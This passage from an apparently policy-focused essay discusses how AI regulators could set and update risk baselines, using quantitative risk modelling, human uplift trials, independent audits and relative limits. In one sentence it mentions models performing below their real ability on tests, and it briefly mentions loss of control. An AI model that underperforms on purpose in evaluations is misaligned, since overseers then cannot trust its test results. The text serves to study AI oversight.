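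Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a harm into smaller parts that experts can estimate more easily. For an attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They apply this calculation in six stages:

1. They choose a set of scenarios by combining types of attackers, targets and methods.
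2. They build a model of each scenario from the factors above.
3. They estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline.
4. They choose indicators of how much AI could help, such as a model's score on a cybersecurity test.
5. Experts estimate how a given score would change each factor.
6. They combine all the estimates into one distribution of possible risks.

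Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each make one serious attempt a year to shut down a payment system. Each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 10% chance of spreading through the network, then a 2.5% chance of causing lasting damage. Each attempt therefore has a 0.05% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 1.0%. A new model that raises the chance of getting in from 20% to 24% raises the yearly chance to about 1.2%, as with the first release in the example above.

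In this method, a group of experts follows a structured procedure to estimate a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and records the spread of results. Murray and colleagues also try AI models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. A regulator should be cautious about using AI models this way, because they could come from the companies whose risk the regulator is estimating.

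The researchers tested their method mainly on cyberattacks and acknowledge that there is little data on harms AI has caused, so they can't yet check most of the results. But the method makes disagreements easier to find. An expert who thinks 1.0% is too high can say whether the regulator has overestimated the number of groups or their chance of getting in.

A regulator could measure some of the factors with volunteers. One group would get a set of tasks and the tools listed in the baseline, and another would get the same tasks and an AI model. The EU code lists these "human uplift studies" among its examples of suitable tests. Developers run similar trials, but a developer gains if the group without its model does well, so it has a reason to recruit skilled volunteers for that group or give them better tools. A regulator could instead test the group without AI once and require all developers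 to use the result.

The trial would need about 1,700 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 24%. With 100 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be more than 11 percentage points, nearly three times the increase itself. Reusing one large group would save money, but later volunteers may differ from the original ones in ways that distort the comparison. The regulator should also start soon, because volunteers who have never relied on AI are becoming harder to find.

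Neither approach produces an ordinary baseline for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero and the reported addition is the whole risk. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover this risk too, but experts have to estimate it without a historical rate to start from. A regulator should require an absolute figure or range for loss of control, and shouldn't let developers use a rival's equally dangerous system as the comparison.

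### When the baseline may change

A fixed baseline that goes out of date can also favor developers. Suppose that after the fifth release, companies improve their ordinary security and halve the risk from every kind of attack. The total risk falls from 2.0% to 1.0%, and the risk without AI falls from 1.0% to 0.5%. If the regulator still uses 1.0% as the baseline, developers can report that AI adds nothing, although it still doubles the risk.

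The baseline can also become too low. If cheaper laboratory equipment made biological attacks easier even without AI, using an old baseline would wrongly attribute part of the increase in risk to AI models. Developers would notice this quickly and have good reason to bring evidence to the regulator. The regulator could therefore lower the baseline whenever it found that the risk without AI had fallen, but raise it only at scheduled reviews, after publishing evidence of a cause unrelated to AI. It should never raise the baseline because of new AI models, since the baseline would then include risk that AI had added.

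The EU chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. That schedule would also be reasonable for a baseline if the regulator kept to it. Most standardized baselines under the Clean Development Mechanism expired without an update, which left some projects with no valid figure. An AI baseline should therefore stay in force until the regulator replaces it.

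A baseline could also fall automatically when its review is overdue, much like the downward adjustment under the Paris Agreement. If a baseline of 1.0% fell by 0.1 points for each year the review was late, it would be 0.8% after two years, and a model that brought the total to 1.4% would exceed the 0.5-point limit. This would give developers a reason to want the review. But the reduction would overstate the added risk if nothing had changed, and any fixed rate would face the objection that Carbon Market Watch raised against the 1% rate in the Paris rules.

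### Separate figures for total and added risk

Someone deciding about the third release needs three figures. The release would bring the total to 1.6%, which is 0.6 points above the reference baseline, and the model itself adds 0.2 points to the risk from the models already on the market. A report could give these figures separately, with the assumptions behind each. The EU code already requires something similar, since developers must compare a model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities.

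The developer should estimate how much risk its own model adds, but it can't reliably estimate the total risk because it doesn't know how well its rivals' safeguards work. The AI Office is better placed to do this because it receives confidential reports from several companies. It could combine them into an estimate for the whole market and let each developer refer to it. An error in the shared estimate would affect every report, but the reports would at least use the same total.

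The regulator must not add up the figures that compare each release with the reference baseline, because each figure includes the effects of the earlier releases. In the example, the figures sum to 3.0 points, although the models together add only 1.0.

The GHG Protocol's rule against subtraction would be useful here. Suppose that a developer's model adds 0.2 points to the risk of a cyberattack, and that the developer also pays hospitals to improve their security, which it says lowers the risk by 0.15 points. It could report both figures, but not a net increase of 0.05 points. The payments may have replaced money the hospitals would have spent anyway, which is the problem of additionality. If the same model also helps companies repair their software, the developer should report the harmful and protective effects separately. It can run a trial to test whether the model helps attackers, but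 the protective effect depends on how many companies actually repair their software.

### Who checks the reports

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the engrossed bill, which preceded the signed law, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

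These rules prohibit a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer still chooses the auditor each year and can switch to a more lenient one. Validators in the Clean Development Mechanism faced the same pressure to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from developers' fees. This would cost the state little, although the regulator would have to find enough qualified people. The EU code already provides for a shortage by allowing developers to go without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody suitable.

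Under the Illinois bill, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer whose framework contains a generous baseline can therefore pass. With a reference baseline, the auditor could check whether the developer had tested the right attackers with the right tools and subtracted the right baseline figure. The EU code requires developers to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Auditors could use these samples to look for tests in which the model performed below its real ability, which a baseline cannot correct.

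### The burden on later developers

The third developer in the example could fairly complain that its model adds the same amount of risk as each of the first two but is the only one to fail the test. A fixed limit could also protect established companies from competition, and developers might rush to release models before others used up the rest of it.

The regulator could address this by requiring all developers to strengthen their safeguards as the total risk approaches the limit. If each company halved the risk its model added, the five models would together add 0.5 points, which is the limit, and all could stay on the market. The first two developers would bear part of the cost, which gives them less reason to rush. The regulator can't solve the problem by ignoring the first two models, because the total risk would still rise.

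This works only while developers can still change their models. If the first company has published its model's weights, nobody can add safeguards to the downloaded copies, and the remaining companies have to make larger cuts. A regulator would therefore have to be stricter about allowing the release of weights than about allowing a release that the company can later restrict. The EU code lets signatories respond to an unacceptable risk by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, but withdrawing or recalling it would achieve little once the weights are public.

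The regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give fairness between companies. Smaller developers could file less detailed reports and ask the regulator for help with testing, as the EU code already allows. They shouldn't receive a higher baseline, because a model is no less dangerous if a small company built it.

### When the uncertainty is larger than the difference

The most serious objection to a numerical baseline is that the estimates are too uncertain. If the risk without AI could be anywhere between 0.3% and 5%, adding 0.2 percentage points looks meaningless. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, so a regulator can't expect experts to agree on a precise figure.

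The uncertainty matters less if the regulator uses the same calculation for both sides of the comparison. In the payment system example, raising the chance of getting in from 20% to 24% raises the yearly risk by about a fifth, whether there are 5 groups or 50, though the size of the risk depends on the number of groups. After the third release, the risk is about 1.6 times the baseline for any plausible number of groups.

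A limit in percentage points is sensitive to this uncertainty. If the true baseline is 0.3%, all five releases together add only 0.3 points and pass a 0.5-point limit. If it is 5%, the first release alone adds 1 point and fails. Under a limit of 1.5 times the baseline, the third release fails in both cases. This relative limit works only if the regulator publishes the calculation, not just the final percentage, and developers change only the factors their models affect. If each developer estimated the total from scratch and divided it by the regulator's figure, the errors would no longer cancel.

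A regulator that uses ratios still needs an estimate of the total risk, because doubling a risk of one in a million may matter much less than raising a risk from 5% to 7%. The errors also don't cancel if a model makes possible an attack that nobody could attempt before, because there is no earlier factor to multiply. For loss of control, where the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined.

The regulator would still have to allow for errors that do not cancel, such as a test that underestimates how much a model helps attackers. The EU code requires a safety margin for such cases. If the regulator lowered the limit from 1.5 to 1.3 times the baseline, the second release would fail instead of the third, so the margin can matter as much as the baseline. Carbon project developers complained that the Paris rules combined several cautious assumptions, each reasonable by itself. An AI regulator could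 avoid the same dispute by applying a single margin at the end of the calculation and publishing its size.
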